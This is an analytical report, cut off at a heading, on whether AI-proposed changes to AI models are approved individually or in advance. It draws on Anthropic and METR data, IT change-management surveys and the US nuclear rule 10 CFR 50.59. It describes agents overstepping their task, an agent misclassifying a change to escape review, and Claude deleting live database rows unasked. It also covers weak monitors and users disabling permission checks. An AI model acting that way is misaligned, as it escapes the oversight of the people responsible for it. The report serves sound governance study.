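# Approving classes of AI model changes in advance versus approving each change

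## Two ways to approve a change to an AI system

Developers keep changing an AI model long after its first version works. They train it on new data, rewrite its instructions, connect it to new tools and offer new versions to users. An organisation can approve these changes in two basic ways. Under case-by-case approval, a person or body decides on each proposed change before anyone makes it. Under standing pre-authorization, or pre-approval for short, that person or body approves in advance every change that falls within stated limits, and reviews individually only changes outside them. Both schemes have a history outside AI. US nuclear plants, for instance, make many changes without prior approval under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59. More recently, AI systems have begun to propose changes to AI models, and they increasingly carry them out.

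In this report, the proposer is whoever puts a change forward, usually an AI system. The reviewer is the person or body with authority to approve or refuse the change. The envelope is the set of written limits a change must stay within to count as pre-approved, and classification is deciding whether a change falls inside the envelope.

### One change under both schemes

Suppose a laboratory offers a model that helps office workers, and uses an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) to improve it. The agent finds that the model handles spreadsheets badly, so it proposes a new data mix for the next fine-tune, a round of further training on selected examples. The share of spreadsheet examples would rise from 5% to 10%, and the share of general conversation would fall by five percentage points.

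The proposal contains the same information under either scheme. It describes the new data mix, where the data came from, the improvement the agent expects and the tests that would show it. It also names the baseline, which is the approved state of the system that the laboratory compares the change against.

The next step is classification, which hardly matters under case-by-case approval, where someone reads every proposal, but under pre-approval determines whether anyone reads the proposal beforehand. Suppose the envelope allows fine-tunes that use only data sources the laboratory has already vetted, change no source's share by more than five percentage points, stay under a fixed computing budget and pass a fixed set of tests before the new version goes into use. The agent's mix fits if it passes the tests, but a mix with spreadsheets from a new supplier would not. If the agent files the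 new supplier's data under "already vetted", it misclassifies the change as inside the envelope. Treating a change as outside the envelope when it belongs inside is also a misclassification, but usually takes up only an hour of a reviewer's time.

Under case-by-case approval, a reviewer now reads the proposal and approves it, rejects it, or asks for another test. Under pre-approval, nobody reviews this particular mix, because the reviewer signed the envelope months ago and so approved many mixes that nobody had yet thought of. A laboratory can support either decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is safe enough in a stated setting. Under pre-approval the argument has to establish far more, because it must hold for every system the envelope permits.

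Halfway through the fine-tune, the agent might discover that a tenth of the spreadsheet files are duplicates and drop them. A reviewer who approved the exact data mix has not, strictly speaking, approved the new one, so the agent ought to go back and ask. If the reviewer instead approved an envelope of acceptable mixes, the agent can carry on as long as the new mix fits within it.

Afterwards the agent files a record, which gives the reviewer's name and reasons if the change was individually approved, or the grounds for the classification if it was pre-approved. An inspector who later looks for wrongly pre-approved changes has little other evidence to use. Under both schemes, somebody tests whether spreadsheets improved and whether anything else got worse, and after a bad result the laboratory can attempt a rollback, a return to an earlier version. Pre-approval also requires somebody to check,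 probably on a sample, whether changes belonged inside the envelope.

If the envelope measures each mix only against the previous one, ten proposals in a row can each add five points and take spreadsheet data from 5% to 55%, with every step inside the limits. The total departure from the baseline that many acceptable changes produce is called cumulative drift. Case-by-case approval has the same problem when reviewers compare each version only with the previous one.

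### The kinds of change

A developer can change several things besides the data mix, and pre-approved limits that suit a new data mix may be useless for those other changes.

- Pretraining is the initial training stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds.
- Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters of an existing model with a smaller, chosen set of examples.
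- In reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A change to the tasks or to the scoring changes what the model learns to do.
- The system prompt is the standing text of instructions that a model receives before a user's message. Editing it leaves the parameters alone and takes effect at once.
- Tools and access determine what the model can reach: a search engine, a command line, a company's network, a password.
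- Release determines who can use a version, from a few employees to the general public.

Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all change a model's parameters. Any one continuous process of doing so counts as a training run, whether it lasts an hour or several months. The effort behind a change is a poor guide to its consequences. Pretraining is expensive enough that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made news by postponing a single run (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Giving an agent a password takes a minute, but it may increase the harm a mistake can cause more than a month of fine-tuning would.

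### How much of the work AI systems already do

A laboratory could read every proposed change if agents proposed only a handful a month. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and in September it published figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. As of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" refers to level AL4 on a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, a person gives a broad instruction and keeps watch while the AI does most of the task itself. More than 90% of the work was at AL4 or the level below it, where AI collaborates under close human direction,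 and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic measured all of this itself, from Slack messages and other work records, with an index it describes as a prototype. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic concedes there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Another laboratory's 26% might mean something quite different. The index also doesn't show whether a person has to approve the work that Claude "leads".

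In November, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). They were confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power spent on training, did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they tentatively guessed AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors probably playing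 a larger part in late 2025.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included, according to Lorica. The benchmark index covers tasks with easily checked answers and might overstate the real gain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The growth rate from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make any gain measured against it look larger. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR was right to treat these polls as very weak evidence, because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company proportionately.

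METR's independence is limited, which affects how far readers can rely on the doubling. The nonprofit accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens for using them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have a range and the judgment of people who saw more evidence, which is better than a company's word alone but well short of a result that others could reproduce.

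For the approval question, how AI speeds up research may matter more than the size of the speedup. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working fully autonomously, with some signs that autonomous contributions would soon grow. People are therefore still closely involved in most decisions, and a laboratory can still choose which ones they keep. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also shows how hard classification can be. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But even with a written limit and extensive internal data, the two did not agree on whether those models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which METR thought plausible.

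The closest thing to direct evidence of pressure on reviewers concerns ordinary software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint on Anthropic's output by June 2026, and relates the company's comparison with Amdahl's law. Under that law, if a fraction *p* of a job goes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if review takes a fifth of the time a change needs and agents do the rest ten times faster, the whole change goes about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than 5 times faster, so any further gain would have to come from shortening the review. That gives a laboratory a motive for pre-approval, but not a reason to think pre-approval is safe.

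### Forms between the two schemes

A laboratory can also choose an arrangement between reading every proposal first and reading none of the pre-approved ones. Under notify and proceed, the agent tells the reviewer about the new data mix and starts the fine-tune at once, so the reviewer can object only after work has begun. Under proceed unless stopped, the agent announces the change and starts if nobody objects within a set period. Under a fixed wait, the change cannot start before a stated time, even if everyone approves it. A laboratory can add a fixed wait to any of the other arrangements. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic adopted a fixed wait in November 2026, requiring a 14-day delay before a new frontier model may help to improve future models.

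The forms of approval differ most clearly when the reviewer is ill for a week. Under case-by-case approval, the change can't go ahead. Under notify and proceed, the fine-tune finishes before the reviewer opens the message. Under proceed unless stopped, it starts on schedule, and consent is recorded although nobody consciously gave it. A fixed waiting period protects against haste, but it doesn't make up for an absent reviewer unless someone uses the time to examine the change.

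Software can also replace the human reviewer. Mint reports that at Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every agent action on the monitored platform before it is executed. In August the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A separate system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week go on to people. Most of these actions are presumably far smaller than a change to a model, but in practice this is approval in advance with an automatic stop, and people review only a tiny fraction of the activity. The block rate alone does not show whether this works, because it would be low if the agents behaved well or if the monitor missed actions it should have blocked.

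### An invented laboratory with 400 changes a week

This report compares the schemes in numbers using a hypothetical laboratory, for which all figures are invented. Its agents propose 400 changes a week: 340 small, 50 medium and 10 large. Small changes include adjusting the spreadsheet mix or rewording a line in a system prompt. Medium changes include a new set of reinforcement-learning tasks, or a new tool for an agent that already has several. A large change might be a pretraining run, access to a sensitive network or a public release.

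Suppose a proper review takes 15 minutes for a small change, an hour for a medium one and eight hours for a large one. Case-by-case approval needs 85 hours a week for the small changes, 50 for the medium and 80 for the large. The total of 215 hours is full-time work for between five and six people on a 40-hour week. If the laboratory pre-approves all the small changes, 130 hours remain. Pre-approval removes 85% of the decisions but only about 40% of the review time, because the large changes take so much longer to review. Checking one small change in twenty after the fact would add back 17 reviews a week, or a little over four hours. The other 323 would go into the model each week without anyone looking at them individually, a total of nearly 16,800 a year.

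## What reviewers catch when they approve every change

Reviewing all 400 of the invented laboratory's weekly changes properly takes 215 hours. Suppose the laboratory has five reviewers who can each spend 30 hours a week on reviews, for a total of 150. If they divide that time evenly, each change gets 22.5 minutes, which is more than a small change needs but far less than the eight hours a pretraining run or a public release needs. If they instead give each of the 340 small changes the time it needs, they have 65 hours left for medium and large changes that need 130.

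Pre-approving the small changes would leave the same five people with 60 changes to review and an average of 150 minutes for each change. They could review all 60 properly and still have 20 hours a week left, which is more than enough to check a sample of the small changes afterwards.

Extra minutes help only if reviewers use them to find problems, though, and the laboratory would miss the problems its reviewers had been catching in small changes. How many it would miss depends on how often a small change is bad and how often a reviewer would notice.

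### Most changes are fine

To review the spreadsheet fine-tune, a person reads the agent's proposed change and the reasons for it, compares the new data mix with the baseline, and considers whether the planned tests would reveal a problem. The change nearly always turns out to be fine.

Changes to banks' software give a rough idea of how rare bad changes are. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, analysed more than a million changes that firms made to live systems in 2019 and reported in *Implementing technology change* that about 1.6% caused an incident. Among the nearly 68,000 changes that firms classed as major, the figure was 3.8%. Both rates count only changes that had already passed the firms' own checks, so the share of faulty proposals was probably higher. Nobody has published a comparable rate for changes to AI models on this scale, and it could be quite different.

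Review is harder when bad changes are rare, even for someone who never gets tired. Suppose 1.6% of the laboratory's 400 weekly changes are bad, which is between six and seven a week, and reviewers stop 80% of the bad changes but wrongly refuse 5% of the good ones. They would stop about five bad changes and refuse about 20 good ones, so four refusals in five would be mistakes. Colleagues will complain about the 20. A bad change that gets through may not cause trouble for months, and by then people may not trace it back to the approval. Reviewers therefore hear much more about refusing too often than about approving too often.

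Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. The FCA found that change advisory boards, the committees that review important changes at many firms, approved over 90% of the major changes they saw. Some boards rejected nothing all year, which led the regulator to question whether they worked as a safeguard. But if 4% of proposals are bad, a perfect board approves 96%. The approval rate doesn't show whether a board rejected the right ones. To find that out, someone has to give reviewers an item known to be bad and count how many reject it.

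### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic ran such a test on Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before many actions, such as running a command on the user's computer. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these requests with an automated check called auto mode, in which a second AI system blocks actions that look risky. Anthropic explained its reasons in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

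The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran even if they did. The company then compared the testers' decisions with those of the automated check on the same commands.

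The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. Subtraction gives 137 commands that both blocked and 110 that both allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
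| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone, and missed 110. If the testers had been just as likely to catch the commands the check missed as the ones it stopped, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 it missed. They caught only 6, which suggests that the commands the software missed were also harder for people to catch. Adding a hurried human approval to an automated check may therefore provide less extra protection than the two catch rates would lead one to expect.

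Testers also got worse as they tired, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The check's block rate stayed flat. The early figure is arguably more worrying, because it means roughly five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command before they had much time to get bored.

In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely, which is plausible because plans arrive less often and describe something the user cares about, while a single command may be hard to judge without knowing what comes next. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because most individual commands are harmless and users can reject a safe plan simply because they prefer another approach. The 39% rate shows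 that people object when they have something substantial to consider, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would catch.

### How far the result carries over to AI models

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it in an announcement that also advertised longer uninterrupted work and higher output. The company does not list the commands it used or say how many harmless ones the check blocked in the same sessions. The number of harmless commands blocked matters because software that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

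The testers were also not protecting their own projects. A developer whose company's database is at stake has more reason to read a command carefully and knows more about what it would destroy. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

Anthropic's data from real use partly addresses the worry about motivation. The company examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Claude did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But an AI model graded the sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to share data. Users were also not randomly assigned to a mode, so people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

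The largest difference is that the study's participants approved commands, while the invented laboratory's reviewers approve training runs. A person decides on a command in seconds, but a reviewer at the laboratory spends at least 15 minutes on a small change, which comes with a stated reason and test results and so is more like a plan. Each of the five reviewers would also see 80 changes a week, so 50 approvals would be spread over about three days instead of one session. For both reasons, the laboratory's reviewers would probably do better than 13.6%. But a harmful data mix can look entirely ordinary, while the commands in the study were clearly dangerous. The experiment is good evidence that a person's approval can mean very little, but it is a poor basis for estimating the catch rate in model development.

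### What developers report about their own approvals

Researchers outside Anthropic found a similar pattern, though their data is self-reported. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write.

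Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, against 67% of other developers, a gap small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This may be because they use agents differently, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used them. People who inspected diffs, the line-by-line listings of what has changed, were less likely to approve several sensitive kinds of action unread. A laboratory could similarly show reviewers exactly how a proposed data mix differs from the baseline, instead of a summary that the agent wrote.

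The sample was not representative, and people may misremember how carefully they check. Still, the answers fit the older research on computer warnings that Wu and colleagues cite, in which people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time.

People who tire of approval requests start writing their own pre-approvals. Anthropic reports that in June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. An organisation that requires case-by-case approval for everything may therefore end up with pre-approval anyway, under limits that individual users set out of irritation.

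Writing limits in advance doesn't automatically solve this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by a researcher named Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on automated review, and others wrote policies about which consequences they would accept. The policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods. But most of the actions that overstepped went ahead because a person explicitly approved them at the time, so participants were poor at both writing policies and judging individual actions. Limits that an expert wrote and tested carefully might work better than the ones these ordinary users wrote for themselves, but the experiment counts against the view that making a decision earlier is enough to improve it.

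### Changes that IT departments approve in advance

IT departments have long divided their changes into those that need an individual decision and those that don't. Many follow ITIL, a set of guidance on running IT services. Under ITIL, a standard change is a low-risk, routine change that staff are already authorized to make. Adding memory or storage is a typical example, but moving to a new content management system needs further review, according to Atlassian's *How change management works in Jira Service Management*.

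Metro State's *Change Management*, a university IT policy, allows pre-approval of a change only if it is low risk, a defined event triggers the request, and the steps are well known, documented and proven. Fine-tuning a model on a new data mix also follows a familiar procedure, but it produces a model that nobody has used before, so the outcome is much less predictable than that of adding memory to a server. The policy is therefore a better precedent for pre-approving repeatable steps than for pre-approving new models.

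For everything else, Metro State University scales the assessment to the risk, according to its *Change Enablement*. Advisory boards were supposed to help with the harder cases. But *ITIL 4 Practitioner Change Enablement* (2023), from AXELOS, the organisation behind ITIL, says that companies often wrongly turned the Change Advisory Board into a Change Approval Board, and that people came to see the whole process as slowing work down.

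### Surveys on outside approval

The best-known evidence against such boards comes from DORA, a research team at Google Cloud that surveys software professionals. In DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required an external body or a senior manager to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the theory that slow approval leads teams to release less often and in larger batches, which carry more risk.

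In the earlier book *Accelerate* (2018), three researchers went further, reporting that external approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery but not with the failure rate. In the passage, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, they call external approval worse than having no approval process at all.

The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence about safety than it seems, so it doesn't fully support that conclusion. DORA sorts teams into performance groups by four measures: how often they release, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they restore service and what share of changes fail. The first two measure delivery speed, and waiting for a board slows delivery almost by definition.

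DORA also recruited its almost 1,000 respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and surveyed them only once. Such a survey can show that heavy approval and poor performance occur together among respondents, but not which came first. DORA itself observes that organisations often add approvals after a run of failures, in which case the failures would explain the approvals. Old technology could also cause both, since the FCA linked it to more failed changes and a nervous organisation might have more committees review changes to it. DORA's statistical model accounted for company size and industry, but could not rule out every explanation of this kind. The link between approval and performance also met a weaker threshold for statistical significance than most other links in the model.

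The measurements are also coarse. DORA's *Survey Questions* lists two statements on approval, one about senior managers and one about external bodies. Respondents rate how strongly they agree with each and estimate their own failure rate as a percentage. A modest benefit from approval could easily go undetected in such rough estimates, but a large one would be harder to miss, so the lack of a measured benefit still counts against the claim that boards prevent most failures.

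A second survey supports the same conclusion but adds little certainty. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) associates effective change management with automated testing and less manual approval, but Puppet sells automation software. Firms with the most traditional approvals were nine times more likely to be highly inefficient, according to Digitalisation World's *Report finds link between self-service platforms and DevOps success*, though efficiency again mostly means speed. The FCA had records of real changes instead of opinions, and its results are more mixed. Firms that frequently released small changes had fewer incidents, but so did firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year.

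DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests to catch errors early, while boards concentrate on coordination and major business decisions. It also warns against treating all changes equally, because reviewers then can't give enough attention to the risky ones. The surveys are therefore evidence against distant reviewers who see a change late, but they don't show that a laboratory can do without a knowledgeable person reading it early.

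### What a person can notice

An envelope covers only the problems that people anticipated when they wrote it. A reviewer reading about the spreadsheet fine-tune might notice that the new files contain employees' salaries, or that the agent took its training examples and its test questions from the same folder. The change could still satisfy every written limit if the data came from a vetted source and the mix stayed within five percentage points. The laboratory can add a rule against such a problem only after someone notices it.

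Developers' reasons for interrupting agents suggest that this ability matters in practice. The most common reasons Wu and colleagues recorded were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than the developer asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A rule can limit how much an agent changes, but judging whether it understood the task requires knowing what the person wanted. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended.

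Some enthusiastic users of automated checks still review their most sensitive work individually. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic about its customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who verifies each action by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure, and who notes that he remains responsible for what happens. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own coding but reads Claude's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. These are only a few examples, from a company with a commercial interest, but they show people choosing individual review where a mistake would be serious or would affect someone else.

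Individual approval also identifies who approved each change. Many regulatory frameworks require someone other than the author to approve a change, so that no one person controls the whole process. If a change goes wrong, an investigator can ask that reviewer what they saw and why they approved it. Under pre-approval, the person who approved the class of changes can explain its limits but may never have heard of the change that went wrong.

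However, a reviewer's name on a record doesn't prove that the reviewer paid attention. In Anthropic's study, 910 testers would have been recorded as approving a dangerous command. A name means more when the reviewer had the time to examine the change and the authority to refuse it. At the hypothetical laboratory, a reviewer who spent 22.5 minutes on a pretraining run would be answerable for a decision that should take eight hours.

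## How US nuclear plants make changes without prior approval

Long after the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed a nuclear plant, the operator keeps making changes, such as replacing pumps, rewriting procedures and running tests. Section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) determines which of these changes the operator can make on its own and which need the NRC's approval first.

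The rule approves a class of changes in advance. Unlike an IT department's list of standard changes, it doesn't name procedures. It lists the effects a change must not have and permits any change without them. The plant's operator both proposes a change and decides whether it qualifies. Its engineers can misclassify a change, a concern that drew wide attention after a tube leak at the San Onofre plant in California in 2012.

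### The safety analysis report as baseline

Before a plant starts up, its owner gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a final safety analysis report. The report describes the plant and analyses a set of accidents, such as a broken pipe that drains cooling water from the reactor, to show that the equipment could handle them.

The current rule, *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* in the Code of Federal Regulations, uses the plant's safety analysis report as its baseline. That baseline covers equipment, its required performance, and the calculations showing that it will meet those requirements. It also covers procedures, including how quickly staff are expected to act. If the report is based on someone opening a valve within ten minutes, a new procedure that takes twelve is subject to the rule. So is a new safety calculation, even if the equipment stays the same.

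Operators must update the report periodically, but any change they make counts as part of it even before the next update. Engineers therefore compare each proposed change with the plant as already modified. This keeps the comparison accurate, but small changes can add up over time.

### From proposal to written record

When an operator wants to replace a pump, its engineers check whether a more specific regulation covers the change, because section 50.59 does not apply when another rule has its own criteria for the change. Changes to emergency plans, for example, have a separate test.

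The engineers also check the technical specifications, which are part of the licence and set conditions for the plant's daily operation, such as how long it may run with a backup generator out of service. If installing the new pump would require changing the wording of these specifications, the operator needs a licence amendment, however small the effect on safety.

The plant next screens the proposal to decide whether it needs a full evaluation. Under the rule, a modification, addition or removal counts as a change only if it affects a design function (a job that the safety report relies on), the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Repainting the pump would affect none of these, so it would be screened out. Under the industry's guidance, plants can also screen out changes whose effect on a design function is neutral or beneficial.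 A change with any adverse effect needs a full evaluation, and the screener must not dismiss the effect as too small to matter.

The full evaluation consists of eight questions. Would the change:

1. make an accident that the report already analyses more than minimally more frequent?
2. make a malfunction of safety-important equipment that the report already analyses more than minimally more likely?
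3. make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse?
4. make the consequences of an analysed malfunction more than minimally worse?
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the report?
6. create the possibility of a malfunction of safety-important equipment with a different result from any in the report?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold radioactive material in, such as the metal tubes around the fuel?
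8. depart from the methods of calculation that the report uses to set the plant's design limits or to show that it is safe?

If the answer to any question is yes, the operator needs a licence amendment before making the change. The operator can't offset a yes with an improvement elsewhere, so a new pump that makes one accident much rarer but another slightly too frequent still needs NRC approval.

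Only questions 1 to 4 allow a minimal increase. A new type of accident requires approval even if it seems mild. Question 8 has a narrow exception for adjustments within an approved method, provided that the results stay essentially the same or make the plant look less safe. An adjustment that makes the plant look safer usually needs approval. An operator may switch to a different method without new approval if the NRC has already approved that method for the same purpose.

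To get an amendment, the operator applies to the NRC. NRC staff review the proposal, and members of the public can request a hearing. The process often takes months. If all eight answers are no, the operator can make the change at once, but it must write down why it didn't need an amendment. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of the evaluation, so the NRC may first read about a pump two years after the plant began using it. The operator keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and those of procedure changes and tests for five years.

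Operators can sometimes start work on a change before they have approval to use it. In *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice announcing the current version of the rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted that an operator may install and test a modification while an amendment is pending, as long as the installation and tests don't themselves need approval. The operator bears the cost if the NRC denies the amendment. This matters for large projects, which can take years to install.

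### What "more than a minimal increase" means in practice

The regulation does not define "minimal". Engineers get their working definition from NEI 96-07, a guidance document by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Its 2000 revision contains these numerical guides:

| What might increase | An increase counts as minimal if |
|---|---|
| How often an accident happens | it is no more than 10%, or the accident stays rarer than one in a million per year |
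| How likely a component is to malfunction | the likelihood no more than doubles |
| The radiation dose from an accident or malfunction | it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the present dose and the legal limit, and the total stays within the NRC's guideline for that accident |

Suppose a plant applying the dose guide calculates that dropping a fuel assembly would expose a person at the site boundary to 5 rem, a unit of radiation dose. The limit for many plants is 25 rem, so an increase of up to 2 rem, a tenth of the 20 rem gap, would meet the first condition. But the NRC's guideline for this accident is 6.3 rem, so a change that raised the dose to 6 rem would count as minimal and one that raised it to 6.5 rem would not.

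The doubling limit is higher than the 10% limit, but it applies to a single component, and the change still has to pass the other questions. If a backup generator became twice as likely to fail, the plant could lose all its power more than 10% more often. It would then need an amendment under question 1, even though it would not under question 2.

In Regulatory Guide 1.187, the NRC endorses all three guides as an acceptable way to comply. They are only guidance, so an operator can justify its answers in another way. The NRC also warns that an example in NEI 96-07 does not automatically apply to every plant.

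In many evaluations, engineers don't calculate a number. They often have no precise failure rate for a particular pump, so they judge from experience and the standards the new pump meets. The guidance lets them treat an increase in frequency as minimal if it is too small or uncertain for them to conclude that the frequency has changed. This is sensible when the engineers know the equipment well, but it would be dangerous if they were uncertain because they knew little about it.

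### A valve that passes and a controller that fails

Suppose a plant has four emergency cooling valves that must open after a pipe break, and the manufacturer has stopped making them. The replacement fails to open 1.3 times in 1,000 attempts, compared with once for the old model. It takes 12 seconds to open instead of 10, but the accident analysis already assumes 15. The technical specifications do not need to change.

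The new valve is slightly less reliable, so the change can't be screened out. The case turns on question 2, where the likelihood of a malfunction rises by 30%, well short of double, so the increase is minimal. On the other questions, a valve that fails to open does not cause a pipe break, water still arrives within the time the analysis assumes, and a stuck valve has the same result as before. The limits and the calculation methods also stay the same. The operator can install the valves, file the evaluation and tell the NRC in its next report.

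Suppose the operator also wants to replace the four separate switches that open the valves with digital controllers that all run the same software. Each controller is more reliable than the switch it replaces, so question 2 doesn't require an amendment. But one software error could keep all four valves shut, and the safety report covers the failure of only one. Because that malfunction would have a different result, question 6 requires an amendment unless the engineers can show that such an error is far less likely than the failures the report covers.

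The controllers might make the plant safer overall, and the NRC might readily approve them. The plant still needs the NRC's approval before installing them, because nobody has examined what would happen if all four valves stayed shut.

### Why the Commission rewrote the rule in 1999

The rule dates from 1962, and the regulator revised some of its criteria in 1968. Until the 1999 rewrite, an operator needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1999 notice, a change involved one if the probability or consequences of an analysed accident or malfunction "may be increased", if it might create a different type of accident or malfunction, or if it reduced the margin of safety behind a technical specification.

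Read literally, "may be increased" covers even the smallest increase. Almost any new pump might be slightly worse than the old one in some respect, so an operator who read the phrase that way would send nearly every change to the NRC. The industry's 1989 guidance, NSAC-125, let engineers disregard increases too small to distinguish from no change, but the NRC never endorsed it. The industry and the NRC also disagreed about where a margin of safety begins and ends.

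Millstone, a Connecticut plant with three reactors, made the dispute urgent. George Galatis, an engineer at the plant's owner, objected that Millstone 1 routinely moved all its fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, although its licensing documents treated this as exceptional. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. All three reactors had shut down by that spring, and Millstone 1 never restarted. In October 1996 the NRC required operators across the country to explain how they kept their plants consistent with their design documents, and in 1997 it fined Millstone's owner $2.1 million.

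Better wording in section 50.59 would not have prevented all of this. When a plant has departed from its safety report for years, the report no longer describes the actual plant, and engineers who rely on it can answer every question correctly for the plant it describes and still misjudge the real one. But the investigations that followed made it hard for operators and the NRC to keep interpreting the rule differently.

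In 1999 the Commission gave up some prior review in return for criteria that operators would apply more consistently. It accepted minimal increases in accident frequency, malfunctions and consequences without prior review. It was stricter about calculations, and replaced the disputed "margin of safety" with the barrier limits in question 7 and the restriction on methods in question 8. The Commission wrote that it wanted to allow "only a small degree of flexibility in methods" when a new method gave less cautious results. Otherwise, an operator could change both the plant and the calculation, and the new calculation could hide a real loss of safety.

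The Commission also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", because people confused the need for approval with a finding that a change was unsafe. The questions are meant to identify changes that the regulator should review, and many of those will turn out to be safe. An AI laboratory would need to make the same distinction, because staff who treat "outside the envelope" as an accusation will have a reason to classify changes as inside it.

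Industry had a large part in shaping the final rule. The NRC received comments from 60 organisations and individuals, including 35 utilities, and 40 commenters endorsed the Nuclear Energy Institute's submission. Most commenters on the definition of "change" wanted operators to be able to screen out changes that did not affect a design function, and the final rule allows this. The companies knew best which reviews were wasting time, so their influence doesn't make the rule lax, but they also gained from having fewer changes reviewed.

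### The changes proposed in 2026

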